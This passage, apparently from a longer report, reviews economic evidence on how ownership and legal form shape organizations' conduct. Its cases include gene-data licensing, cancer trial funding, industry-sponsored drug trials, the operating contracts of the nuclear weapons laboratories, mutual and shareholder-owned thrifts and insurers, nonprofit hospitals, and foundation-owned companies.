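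The need for a license can stop a worthwhile product even though both sides would gain from a deal. Suppose a company could develop a test for $6 million and earn $10 million from it. Before spending anything, it would pay up to $4 million for a license. If it negotiates only after developing the test, the $6 million is gone and Celera can demand almost the whole $10 million. A company that foresees this may never start. It could negotiate first, but then it has to reveal its idea to Celera, which develops tests itself. Celera's terms also seem to have put off academics who owed it nothing. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure she could share the data with her own graduate students.

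The study shows the effect of a contract, and legal form matters here only because Celera's investors needed something to sell. A university could impose the same terms, and a company can give its data away. The study also doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised an early draft after the company appeared, and many observers credit the competition. Getting the whole genome sooner could well have been worth more than the loss on 6 percent of the genes. Williams suggests that a government could have had both faster sequencing and open data by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

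### Cancer trials that take too long to pay

Celera's restrictions affected what other people could do with its results. It is harder to study which research a company chooses to do, because the projects it rejects leave no record. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) avoided this problem by studying cancer drugs, where one can list all the groups of patients a company might have tried to help.

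Cancer drug trials usually have to show that patients live longer, so they take longer when patients would survive for years anyway. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, and one for early prostate cancer took 18. American patents last 20 years from filing, and companies typically file when they discover a drug. If a company filed on the day each trial began, it would have 17 years left to sell the drug for advanced cancer without competition and 2 years for the early-cancer drug, though American law can restore up to five of the lost years. A company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government body, paid for the long one.

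The same pattern holds across cancer research from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread widely, about 10 percent of whom survived five years. Just over 6,000 were for patients with early, localized cancer, about 70 percent of whom survived five years. Only 523 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Blood cancers help test whether early cancers attract fewer trials because they are harder to study or because their patients want new drugs less. Regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a leukemia drug works, so leukemia trials can be short even when patients live a long time. Among blood cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. Blood cancers with poor survival, where using these measures saves little time, attracted about as many trials as other cancers with similar survival, so researchers don't seem to have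 favored blood cancers in general.

A sensible government would also prefer faster projects, other things being equal, so the effect of ownership has to be judged by comparing publicly funded trials with company-funded ones. For every 10-percentage-point rise in five-year survival, there were about 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer company-funded ones. Roughly 120 trials with a known funder lasted more than 20 years, and all were publicly funded except six whose dates look like typing errors. Regulators had approved six drugs for preventing cancer, four based on a quicker substitute for counting cancers or deaths and two based on publicly funded trials.

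Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have lived about 890,000 more years in total if every cancer had a way to shorten trials like the one for blood cancers. This estimate doesn't isolate the effect of leaving research to companies, because shorter trials would also have led governments to run more of them. The funder is also unknown for about half of the trials.

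The study can't determine why companies avoid long trials. Managers may care too much about the next few years, or companies may be responding sensibly to patents that expire. If managers are too impatient, the owner matters, and a foundation that never has to sell its shares might do better. If patents are the reason, a nonprofit that lived on patent income would avoid the same trials. Budish and colleagues cite research by Bernstein in which companies listed on the stock market did lower-quality research than privately held ones, which suggests that investors matter too, but Bernstein did not directly measure how long projects took. Public funders may also have chosen long trials because companies had left them undone, in which case a government might choose differently if it were the only funder.

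### Who paid for the trial

Drug companies also test their own products, and doctors rely on the results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would.

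The companies' studies did as well as the others on the usual checks of method, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. Sloppy methods therefore don't explain the difference. But the companies' conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the favorable tone came from how the results were written up.

A 2010 study by Bourgeois and colleagues placed nonprofit funders between companies and the government. It found positive results in 85 percent of trials funded by companies, 72 percent of those funded by nonprofits and other nonfederal institutions, and 50 percent of those funded by the government. This order fits an effect of legal form, but the trials also differed in stage. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* notes that companies' trials tended to be at a later stage, when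 the drug had passed earlier tests. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials that companies funded alone and 80 percent of those they funded with others. Those shares are probably higher than for ordinary trials, since trials of drugs that work are more likely to be highly cited.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics that had different funders, so companies' skill in choosing which drugs to test can't explain the differences in results. For example, Wyeth, which sold the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials against its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only 1 of the 3 with other funders.

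Across all the drugs, a medicine looked 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer funded the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without that funding. Doses, trial length and the patients' age and severity of illness differed little between funders, and adjusting for them barely changed the result. Most of the gap arose because some trials were never published. Suppose two drugs are equally good and a company runs ten trials comparing them. By chance, its own drug wins five. If the company publishes those five and only two of the others, a doctor who reads the journals will see its drug win five of seven trials, even though no data were falsified.

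From 2005 the leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, which makes missing results easier to notice. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after the rule, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Attitudes to openness were changing in the same years, so the rule may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result resembles what happened with for-profit nursing credentials, which employers stopped marking down once the job required an outside license. In both cases, the owner's interest mattered less when outsiders could check the work. Oostrom calculates that if doctors and regulators took sponsored results at face value, discounting them properly would be associated with about 10 percent fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs.

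### The nuclear weapons laboratories

Among research organizations that have changed operators, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons are probably the most similar to a high-stakes AI laboratory. The government owns Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and pays contractors to run them. The University of California, a public university, had run Los Alamos and Livermore since they were founded. In 2004, after safety and security failures at Los Alamos drew national criticism, Congress required the government to open both contracts to competition.

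Two new companies won the contracts. One took over Los Alamos in 2006 and was owned by the University of California and three engineering firms, Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and URS. The other took over Livermore in 2007 and had the same four owners plus Battelle, a research nonprofit. Both labs therefore moved from a public university to a profit-seeking company that the same university partly owned. In 2018 the Los Alamos contract passed to another company, owned by the University of California, Battelle and the Texas A&M University System, none of which has shareholders.

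Many staff members thought the new companies harmed morale and science. Congress asked for an investigation, which led to *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2012), a report by the National Research Council of the National Academies. The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, is the part of the Department of Energy that oversees the laboratories. The council's committee interviewed about 100 employees and held open sessions that managers stayed away from.

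#### Fees and costs

The university had received less than $10 million a year for running each laboratory. To attract companies, the NNSA raised the fee to about $60 million at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore, where 70 percent depended on performance. These fees were only about 3.5 percent of what each laboratory received from the Department of Energy for science and engineering. The new operators also had to pay more toward pensions and, at Los Alamos, a state tax from which the university had been exempt. In all, the change cost the laboratories' budgets roughly $100 million a year, though estimates vary widely. For Livermore alone, the committee calculated $70 million and the laboratory's director $130 million. The government recovered some of this because it no longer paid into the university's pension system, but it did not return that money to the laboratories, so they had less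 to spend on research.

#### Scientific culture and safety

The National Research Council committee found no evidence that managers had skewed the science to earn their fees, though it repeatedly asked for examples. Staff turnover was only 4 or 5 percent a year, apart from layoffs at Livermore, and Los Alamos had more postdoctoral researchers than ever. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but the committee also relied on the laboratory directors' word that they put the public interest first, and directors of a company that earns performance fees could hardly say otherwise. The committee studied how the laboratories were managed and did not assess whether their science had got better or worse.

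The committee found a more serious problem between the laboratories and the NNSA, calling their relationship "broken". Officials had stopped trusting the laboratories and had begun to dictate details. Employees needed approval to buy office supplies or take a computer home, and experiments required so much paperwork that people were discouraged from doing them. Much of this distrust came from the earlier failures at Los Alamos. The committee thought that safety and security had since improved enough to need no special attention, and that the burden could be eased. This was too optimistic about Los Alamos, because in 2014 a drum of radioactive waste packed there burst in an underground repository in New Mexico and released radiation.

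#### The case against award fees

Later panels were more critical of the fees. In 2014 a panel set up by Congress and led by Norman Augustine and Admiral Richard Mies concluded that award fees had diverted "substantial energy and resources" from the laboratories' mission (Mies 2016, *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, testimony to Congress). It recommended a fixed fee, with longer contracts as the main reward for good work. The DOE Lab Commission (2015), which reviewed the Department of Energy's laboratories more broadly, also favored fixed fees, based on the financial and reputational risks contractors took.

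In September 2022, a panel of six NNSA employees wrote that paying contractors each year for meeting a list of milestones could put their profits in conflict with national security, according to Leone's *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts*. Defense Daily's *Ditch Award Fees For Prime Contractors* reported that the panel also saw no "lasting benefit" from the contractors' parent companies. The first recommendation in slides by Tilden (2023), one of the effort's leaders, is a plan to end award fees.

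The 2012 committee and the later panels may not disagree. A manager can avoid biasing the science and still waste weeks documenting milestones. The panels also criticized the way the government pays, which doesn't have to depend on legal form, since the government could pay a fixed fee to a profit-seeking company or an award fee to a university.

#### Why the case cannot settle causation

The evidence comes from only two laboratories, which changed operators a year apart. Both were under the same agency, and their new operators had largely the same owners. Pensions, taxes and fees changed at the same time, and Livermore then laid off staff, so even a clear decline in the science would have several possible causes. Sandia is the closest thing to a control group, because the same company had run it since 1993 for a steady fee of about $25 million. Its staff had many of the same complaints,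 which is one reason the committee did not blame the new contracts for them. But that company was also profit-seeking, so the comparison can show only that the change of operator did not cause the shared problems, not how Sandia would have fared under a university.

The timing also suggests that the contractors did not start the decline in trust. Mies said in 2016 that trust had been declining for two decades, so the decline began about ten years before the University of California lost its sole control. He traced the wider trouble to the end of the Cold War, when political leaders lost interest in nuclear weapons, and to the culture of the Department of Energy. About 50 studies had preceded his panel's, many with similar findings.

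The second change at Los Alamos, in 2018, removed the engineering firms, so it might have been a useful test. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) found that relations between the NNSA and its contractors had improved since the Augustine–Mies panel called them "dysfunctional". But the finding covered contractors at all the NNSA's sites, so the new owners at Los Alamos can't be the whole reason.

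How the government pays may soon change again. On April 30, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to use more fixed-price contracts, which could affect the weapons complex, according to Exchange Monitor's *Trump order seeks shift to firm fixed-price government contracts*. Under the fixed fee that the panels wanted, the government covers the laboratory's costs and the contractor earns, say, $40 million whatever those costs are. Under a fixed price of $1.04 billion for work that costs $1 billion, the contractor also earns $40 million, but it can earn $60 million by cutting $20 million of safety checks that the contract doesn't mention. The private prison contractor in Hart and colleagues' model is in the same position, and a university would be too, except that it has no shareholders to pay.

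## Ownership and financial risk

A contractor who skips safety checks is sure to save money but takes a small risk of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Disasters at weapons laboratories are rare, so it is hard to tell there whether some owners take this risk more readily than others. Banking and insurance offer better evidence, because risky choices affect the accounts within a few years and researchers can count the failures.

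### Who keeps the gains and who bears the losses

Suppose an organization can choose between a certain profit of 10 and an even chance of 0 or 30. An owner who keeps everything prefers the gamble, which is worth 15 on average. If a rule caps the owner's return at 12, the gamble is worth only 6 on average, so the owner takes the certain 10. The same reasoning applies to capped investors, such as OpenAI's before the company dropped its profit cap. A nonprofit manager on a fixed salary is in a similar position, since a win adds little to the salary and a large loss could end the job.

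This caution led the capped owner to pass up a gamble worth more than the certain profit. The cap would make no difference if the certain profit were less than 6, the value of the gamble under the cap. If it were 4, the capped owner would also gamble.

Limited liability adds a second reason for shareholders to take risks, because they cannot lose more than they invested. Suppose the gamble is now an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 30, which averages zero. Shareholders who have invested 5 either gain 30 or lose 5, an average gain of 12.5, so they prefer the gamble to the certain 10. If it fails, lenders or insurers lose the other 25. Shareholders who have invested 30 would bear the whole loss themselves, so they would refuse the gamble. The incentive to gamble is therefore strongest when owners have little of their own money invested, as in a firm close to bankruptcy or one that a private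 equity fund has bought mostly with debt.

Lenders usually charge risky borrowers more. But savers with government-insured deposits have little reason to ask what their bank does with the money, so the bank can take more risk without paying more for its funds.

### Savings institutions owned by depositors or shareholders

American savings institutions, known as thrifts, take deposits and make mostly home mortgage loans. Some have shareholders. Others are mutuals, in which the depositors have the claim on earnings and whatever remains if the thrift closes. Depositors cannot sell this claim, and most either don't vote for the board or let the managers vote for them. Managers of a mutual are therefore nearly as free from outside pressure as those of a nonprofit. Mutual and shareholder-owned thrifts follow the same regulations.

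Many thrifts failed in the 1980s, and the fund that insured their deposits collapsed. Thomson (1993) estimated in *The Cost of Buying Time* that paying depositors and disposing of the failed thrifts' assets would eventually cost around $200 billion in 1990 dollars, much of it taxpayers' money.

Mutual thrifts took less risk than shareholder-owned thrifts in the 1980s. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that shareholder-owned thrifts had more variable profits between 1982 and 1988. Thrifts that converted from mutual to shareholder ownership invested more in risky assets afterward, and their profits became more variable. Cordell, Mac Donald and Wohar (1993) used different measures of risk for 1981 to 1989 and also found that shareholder-owned thrifts were riskier. Thrifts that had converted before 1980, when managers faced fewer restrictions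 after a conversion, were also riskier.

*A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) illustrates the incentive by following two thrifts from 1983 to 1988. They were similar until one converted to shareholder ownership and adopted a riskier strategy. That thrift eventually failed, but it had already made large payments to its controlling shareholders. One pair proves little about thrifts in general, though the payments are what one would expect from the theory of limited liability.

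Selection may explain part of the difference in the 1980s. Regulators didn't have the money to close every insolvent thrift, so they encouraged mutuals to convert and bring in new capital. A nearly insolvent thrift has a strong reason to gamble whatever its legal form, so some of the risk that followed conversions may have come from that weakness.

#### The housing boom and bust

*Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) avoids much of this problem by studying a boom that began in 2001, when thrifts were in fairly good health. At the end of 2006, its sample had 1,160 thrifts with less than $10 billion in assets, including 743 mutuals. By the end of 2013, about 17 of the mutuals (2.3 percent) and about 48 of the shareholder-owned thrifts (11.5 percent) had failed.

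Mutuals still failed significantly less often after adjustment for capital, earnings, types of loan and the severity of the local slump. An otherwise average thrift had a predicted failure rate of about 2.5 percent, but the rate would have been 4.4 percent if every thrift had been shareholder-owned. This gap is much smaller than the unadjusted one, but the adjustment probably hides part of the effect of ownership, because ownership may have influenced which loans managers chose. Adjusting for crowded rooms can hide an effect of nursing home ownership in the same way.

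Thrifts that lent heavily to property developers for construction were more likely to fail. About a quarter of those with at least 20 percent of their assets in construction loans failed, while thrifts with many home loans were no more likely to fail than others, despite the mortgage crisis. Between 2001 and 2006, mutuals increased the share of their assets in construction loans by about 1.8 percentage points less than shareholder-owned thrifts did, a large difference given that the median thrift had only 3.6 percent of its assets in these loans.

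Mutuals also grew more slowly, were less likely to use deposits bought through brokers, and had steadier earnings relative to their capital. The last difference is the least certain. About a sixth of the thrifts, mostly shareholder-owned, had disappeared by 2006, usually because another institution bought them, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Balla and colleagues corrected for this. The correction gave them no reason to doubt the results on growth and construction loans.

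Mutuals may be careful partly because they cannot sell shares to recover from a loss. Since 1987, however, a mutual has been able to set up a holding company that sells a minority stake to investors while the depositors keep control. In 2006 the sample included 67 of these hybrids. The typical hybrid was larger than mutuals in general, had grown faster, and had less capital and more construction loans. Only one hybrid failed, but seven or eight would have failed at the rate of shareholder-owned thrifts. This suggests that outside investors don't necessarily make an organization reckless if they don't control it, although the hybrids also had more capital than shareholder-owned thrifts.

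Mutual managers' freedom from outside pressure makes them cautious. It can also let them overpay themselves or run the thrift badly, which was economists' main concern in the 1960s, when few thrifts failed. Later evidence on efficiency is mixed. Mester, cited by Balla and colleagues, found that Californian mutuals were inefficient in 1982, but that by 1991 shareholder-owned savings and loans were on average less efficient than mutuals.

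### Insurers

Policyholders own a mutual insurer, so its owners and customers are the same people, whereas in an insurer with shareholders they are separate groups (Laux and Muermann 2006, *Mutual versus Stock Insurers*). Shareholders may gain from a gamble that, if it fails, leaves the company unable to pay claims. Policyholders who own the insurer would be gambling with the money that pays their own claims.

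In *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures*, Lamm-Tennant and Starks (1993) compared property and liability insurers owned by shareholders with those owned by policyholders. They measured risk by how much an insurer's loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to cover claims, varied from year to year. Loss ratios varied more at shareholder-owned insurers, which also did relatively more of their business in riskier types of insurance and riskier states.

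This is weaker evidence about conduct than the thrift failures, because an insurer's job is to take on risk and somebody has to insure houses on a hurricane coast. Causation may also run the other way, since an insurer that expects to need new capital after a storm has a good reason to choose shareholder ownership.

### Nonprofit hospitals after investment losses

A for-profit hospital's shareholders absorb its losses, while a nonprofit has to absorb its own. Fisman and Hubbard's *Endowments, Governance, and the Nonprofit Form* found strong evidence that nonprofits use their endowments to keep spending steady when income falls. The 2008 stock market crash shrank many endowments.

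Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017), in *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?*, compared hospitals that lost a lot in the 2008 stock market crash with hospitals that lost little. Each hospital's loss depended on its earlier investments and was unrelated to local unemployment, so a fall in local demand for care is unlikely to explain what followed. At the pace the hospitals were recovering, they would have needed nearly 35 years to make up their losses, although the margin of error allows for as few as eight.

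Hospitals with larger losses cut back on psychiatric emergency care, trauma care and outpatient addiction treatment, all of which are unprofitable. Nonprofits had offered a little over a third of these three services on average, and the average loss lowered that share by about two percentage points. Profitable services such as heart surgery did not change detectably, and neither did costs per patient or free care. Prices didn't rise at the average hospital, but they probably did at a small group of prestigious hospitals with more power over what insurers pay. Only the cut in unprofitable services remained significant after the researchers adjusted for having tested several possible responses, which makes a chance finding more likely.

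The cuts are evidence that nonprofits had been giving up profit for their patients, because a hospital that had always maximized profit would have had no money-losing services left to cut. The cuts also shifted some of the investment risk onto people who needed psychiatric or addiction care and had no say in how the hospital invested.

Nonprofit hospitals respond to investment gains much as companies do. Adelino, Lewellen and Sundaram (2015), in *Investment Decisions of Nonprofit Firms*, found that these hospitals' capital spending rose by 10 to 28 cents for each dollar they received from financial assets, which is similar to earlier estimates for shareholder-owned corporations. Much of the extra money went into large equipment such as MRI machines, according to *Handle With Care*, from the Tuck School of Business. Investment gains don't increase a town's need for scanners, but hospitals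 that were short of money responded most, so some were probably making purchases they had put off.

Executive pay, other salaries and perks did not respond significantly to the investment gains. This fits poorly with the Glaeser–Shleifer model, in which nonprofit managers take a surplus as perks, though managers might take them too slowly for the study to detect.

Nonprofit hospitals also make risky investments. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit hospitals are embracing high-risk, high-reward investment portfolios. Is that a problem?* describes a University of Chicago study of nearly 2,400 nonprofit hospitals, whose investments grew from $189 billion in 2010 to $296 billion in 2023, adjusted for inflation. Holdings such as private equity and hedge funds rose from 6.3 percent of the hospitals' total assets in 2012 to 9.3 percent in 2023. Some nonprofit hospitals also form joint ventures with private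 equity firms, and the Petrie-Flom Center (2026) cites a count of more than 500 such ventures.

The theory of capped returns seems to predict that managers will be more cautious if they cannot keep the gains from taking risks. This assumes that they personally lose something when a gamble fails, but a hospital executive may keep the same salary even if a failed gamble leads to the closure of a psychiatric unit.

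### Companies that foundations own

Foundations own some large businesses, including Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Such foundations, often called industrial foundations, have no owners to demand dividends, and their charters usually oblige them to keep the company. A foundation also controls OpenAI, but most research on such ownership concerns Denmark, which has enough of these companies for statistical comparison.

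*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations had less debt, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other owners. Lenders also seem to regard foundation-controlled companies as safer, since they charge them lower interest rates and attach fewer conditions to their loans (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance*, 2024). In Germany, Austria and Switzerland, foundation-owned companies had slower sales growth than similar companies, and the gap was widest among the fastest growers. Foundation-owned companies appear to avoid the risks of very rapid expansion.

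Selection is a serious problem in the evidence on foundation ownership, because founders typically give a foundation a company that has already done well, and companies that fail early never get that far. Foundation-owned companies may therefore survive longer partly because they were strong before the foundation took over. No outside event decided which companies went to foundations, and the evidence is weaker than that on thrifts, where Balla and colleagues could follow both kinds through the same boom and bust. Some of the researchers also favor foundation ownership. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the evidence, recommends that regulators around the world encourage it.

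### Harm to people outside the organization

These studies measure risk to an organization's own money, not harm to third parties, who are neither its customers nor its owners. The two coincide for thrifts, because taxpayers bear a failed thrift's losses once its own money runs out. In most industries, an organization can do great damage without coming close to bankruptcy, or go bankrupt and hurt hardly anyone except its investors.

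Suppose a foundation owns a chemical plant with no debt and assets of $500 million. Each year the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that would do $5 billion of damage to the surrounding town. A safety system costing $1 million a year would prevent it. The town's expected loss is $5 million a year, so the system is worth buying. But the plant can lose only the $500 million it has, which makes its own expected loss $500,000 a year, half the cost of the system. An owner who cares only about average returns would not buy it, whatever the plant's legal form.

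A financially cautious owner might still buy the system. A foundation whose charter requires it to preserve the company may fear losing everything enough to pay more than twice the average loss to prevent it. That caution would also protect the town, but not from pollution that nobody can trace to the plant, because such pollution never puts the foundation's money at risk.

Some evidence suggests that foundation-owned companies treat outsiders better. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that, across 28 countries, foundation-owned companies had environmental, social and governance scores 7.7 to 8.3 points higher than conventional companies. These scores can depend on a company's published policies as well as its conduct, and they are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters.

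An operator with little to gain from taking risks can still run a dangerous site badly. The University of California had no shareholders and earned only a small fee for running Los Alamos, but safety and security failures under its management led the government to open the contract to competition.

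## Competition and the need for capital

A foundation that wants a safer plant, or a nonprofit hospital that wants a psychiatric unit, can have it only as long as the organization covers its costs. Competition and the need for capital make that harder, and can push organizations with different legal forms to behave alike. Competitors may take the profitable customers who paid for unprofitable work. An organization that needs a large investment but cannot sell shares has to borrow the money, earn it or change its legal form.

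### When rivals take the profitable patients

Suppose a nonprofit hospital earns 100 a year from heart surgery, loses 60 on its psychiatric emergency unit and loses 40 on patients who cannot pay, so it breaks even. A for-profit hospital opens nearby, offers heart surgery but no psychiatric care, and takes half of the surgery patients. Economists call this cream-skimming. The nonprofit now runs a deficit of 50. It can close the psychiatric unit or add another profitable service that earns 50. Either step makes it look more like the for-profit, although its managers' goals have not changed.

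The best-known economic model of markets that nonprofits and for-profits share predicts that the two will differ even under competition. *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector* (Philipson and Lakdawalla, 2001) assumes that some founders value serving people for its own sake. Suppose a nursing home of the most efficient size costs $200 per resident per day. For-profits enter when the price is above $200 and leave when it is below, so the price settles at $200. A founder who values each extra day of care at $20 acts as if the price were $220, and adds residents until the last one costs $220 a day. This home ends up larger than the for-profits, and its average cost is above $200, so it would lose money as an ordinary company. Since there are no profits to distribute, the founder gives up nothing by accepting the non-distribution constraint, and gains tax breaks and donations.

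If there were enough such founders, they would push the price below $200 and every for-profit would leave. Where both forms survive, such founders must be scarce, and for-profits serve the remaining residents. In a town with 1,000 residents in care, nonprofits might house 300 and for-profits 700. If another 100 people need care, for-profits house them too. The nonprofits' behavior doesn't change, so it should not depend on how many for-profits surround them.

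Lakdawalla and Philipson (1998) argue in *Nonprofit Production and Competition* that more competition should raise the nonprofit share, because it reduces the profit a founder gives up by choosing nonprofit status. They also predict that public subsidies should lower the share. Data on long-term care in American states from 1989 to 1994 fit both predictions.

Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, object that the model assumes a fixed number of altruistic founders and an unlimited supply of profit-seeking ones, and that its result changes if both numbers vary with the market. The model also has one product at one price, so it leaves out competition for the more profitable patients. It may be a better description of nursing homes that offer similar care to one another than of hospitals that use one service to pay for another.

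### Nonprofits with for-profit neighbors

In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan (2000) compared how nonprofit hospitals in areas with many for-profits and those in areas with few responded to California's extra payments for treating Medicaid patients. Those with many for-profit neighbors responded significantly more strongly. Duggan found that financial constraints did not explain the difference, and attributed it to stiffer competition in areas with for-profit hospitals. The nonprofits' governing boards also differed between the two kinds of area, which he took as support for the idea that for-profit neighbors make nonprofits more profit-oriented.

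This changes how to read his other finding, that nonprofits and for-profits in California responded alike. That finding was an average over nonprofits with very different neighbors, and part of the similarity may have come from those neighbors. The evidence for the neighbors' influence is weaker than the evidence for the average response, because the state imposed the payments on every hospital at once, but nobody assigned for-profits to areas at random. The published version, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals* (Duggan 2002), reports that other observable differences between the areas did not explain the result, so only unobserved differences could still do so.

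Horwitz and Nichols looked for the same influence in 45 services at urban American hospitals from 1988 to 2005. For each hospital they calculated the for-profit share of the surrounding market, giving more weight to larger and closer hospitals. They then compared markets where that share was above 15 percent with those where it was below 10 percent.

Nonprofits in markets with more for-profits were 4.8 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery and 5.8 points more likely to offer MRI scans, both profitable services. They were 5.9 points less likely to offer HIV treatment and 6.0 points less likely to offer psychiatric emergency care, both unprofitable. Horwitz's earlier study found a gap of about 7 points between nonprofits and for-profits in offering psychiatric emergency care. For this service, the ownership of other hospitals in the market seems to matter almost as much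 as a nonprofit's own legal form. For-profits did not respond consistently to the ownership of other hospitals in their markets.

Horwitz and Nichols used these patterns to judge what nonprofit hospitals are trying to do:

| If nonprofit hospitals | Profitable services near for-profits | Unprofitable services near for-profits | Profit margins near for-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide as much care as they can afford | More | Fewer | No change |
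| Fill the gaps that other hospitals leave | Possibly more | More | No clear prediction |
| Seek profit as for-profits do | No change | No change | No clear prediction |
| Are a mixture of the first and third kinds | More | Fewer | Higher |
| **What the study found** | More | Fewer | No detectable change |

The results are consistent with nonprofit hospitals spending as much as they can on care but having to earn the money first. They don't fit well with the hope that nonprofits meet needs that for-profits leave unmet. The result on margins is the least certain, because hospitals' reported margins vary widely from year to year and a modest difference could easily go unnoticed. Even with that result, Horwitz and Nichols could not rule out that some nonprofits are profit-seekers in disguise, because these might make up only a small share of all nonprofits.

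Nonprofit hospitals may also imitate for-profit competitors. Horwitz cites case studies in which nonprofits adopted the billing procedures of for-profits in the same market. Silverman and Skinner's finding that nonprofits among many for-profits upcoded nearly as much as their rivals is consistent with this. A hospital may have to close a unit because it lost patients to a rival, but it can copy a rival's billing method without losing any patients.

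#### Whether the neighbors are the cause

For-profit companies choose where to build. If they prefer prosperous suburbs where many people have good insurance and few need psychiatric emergency care, nonprofits in those suburbs will offer more surgery and less psychiatry even if no for-profit arrives. Horwitz and Nichols raise this explanation themselves. They cite research by Norton and Staiger, which found that nonprofits and for-profits in the same kind of location gave similar amounts of charity care, but for-profits tended to locate where fewer people needed it.

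They controlled for the age, income, education, occupations and travel times of the surrounding population. They also reclassified each market by its for-profit share in the first year of the data, so that for-profits arriving later could not affect the result, and the estimates changed only modestly. These checks make the neighbors a more likely cause, but a for-profit that opened well before 1988 could still have chosen its site for reasons the census does not record.

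The evidence on rural hospitals is less settled. *Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2011) estimated that 15.5 percent of rural nonprofits would offer psychiatric emergency care in markets with for-profit competition, compared with 23.1 percent in other markets. Rural nonprofits near for-profits offered fewer unprofitable services overall under every statistical method used, but whether they offered more or fewer profitable services depended on the method.

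The home health figures are also mixed. Horwitz and Nichols say this service grew more steeply near for-profits while it was profitable, but by their figures the share of nonprofits offering it rose by 25 percentage points there and 29 elsewhere. After Medicare cut its payments, the share fell by 8.4 points near for-profits and 6.7 elsewhere, a small difference in the expected direction. They say they cannot tell whether cream-skimming or the character of the markets explains the rural pattern.

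For-profit hospitals do not always raise spending or worsen care in their area. Kessler and McClellan (2001), in *The Effects of Hospital Ownership on Medical Productivity*, studied older Medicare patients with new heart attacks from 1985 to 1996. Areas with for-profit hospitals spent about 2.4 percent less on hospital care, and patients had virtually the same health outcomes. Those areas also had more competition among hospitals, so ownership may not account for all of the difference.

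#### Protection from competition

Even if competition wears down a nonprofit's mission, the evidence does not show that shielding nonprofits from rivals helps. Simpson and Shin, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that nonprofit hospitals charge higher prices when they have more market power, measured by either the concentration of hospitals in the county or the distance to the nearest competitor. Higher prices could still pay for the mission, but Capps and colleagues found no extra free care at nonprofits with less competition. The kind of rival a nonprofit faces may therefore matter more than the number of rivals.

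### How nonprofits can improve for-profits

In nursing homes, Grabowski and Hirth (2003) found influence in the opposite direction. A larger nonprofit share of the market raised quality in for-profit homes and in the market as a whole. They used instrumental variables because nonprofits may be more common in places where care would be good anyway.

The likely mechanism depends on families who know they cannot judge care. Suppose 100 families choose among for-profit homes, and 40 of them cannot tell good care from bad. A home earns $10 a day from each resident if it provides good care and $30 if it skimps, but only families who cannot tell will stay with a home that skimps. If these homes shared the 100 families equally, they would earn $1,000 a day in total by providing good care and $1,200 by skimping, so they would skimp.

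Now suppose a nonprofit opens, and 30 of the families who cannot judge care choose it because they trust its legal form. Of the remaining 70 families, only 10 cannot judge care. The for-profits now earn $700 by providing good care and $300 by skimping, so they provide good care. Those 10 families get good care because of a nonprofit they never used. Grabowski and Hirth say their results fit this account of nonprofit status as a signal, though better care could also spread in other ways, such as nurses moving between homes.

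The example requires families to trust the right homes. If profit-seekers can easily adopt the nonprofit form, as the owners of some converted colleges may have done, nonprofit status stops being a useful signal and for-profit homes have less reason to improve.

### What comparisons within a market miss

Most studies of ownership compare organizations of different legal forms, often within the same area to remove differences between places. Such comparisons can badly understate the effect of legal form. Suppose for-profit nursing homes score 60 out of 100 for quality in a town without nonprofits. In a similar town where nonprofits run half of the homes, the nonprofits score 80 and the for-profits 76. A comparison within the second town would show a gap of only 4 points, but if the nonprofits are the reason its for-profits do better, their presence has raised the average from 60 to 78.

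For-profits also narrow the gap by influencing nonprofits. If a nonprofit hospital closes its psychiatric unit because a for-profit opens across town, a later comparison will show two hospitals without one, and ownership will appear to make no difference. Grabowski and Hirth criticized much of the nursing home literature for recording each home's legal form but ignoring the mix of forms around it. The small average gaps that Einav and colleagues found among nursing homes may therefore understate the effect of having nonprofits in the industry.

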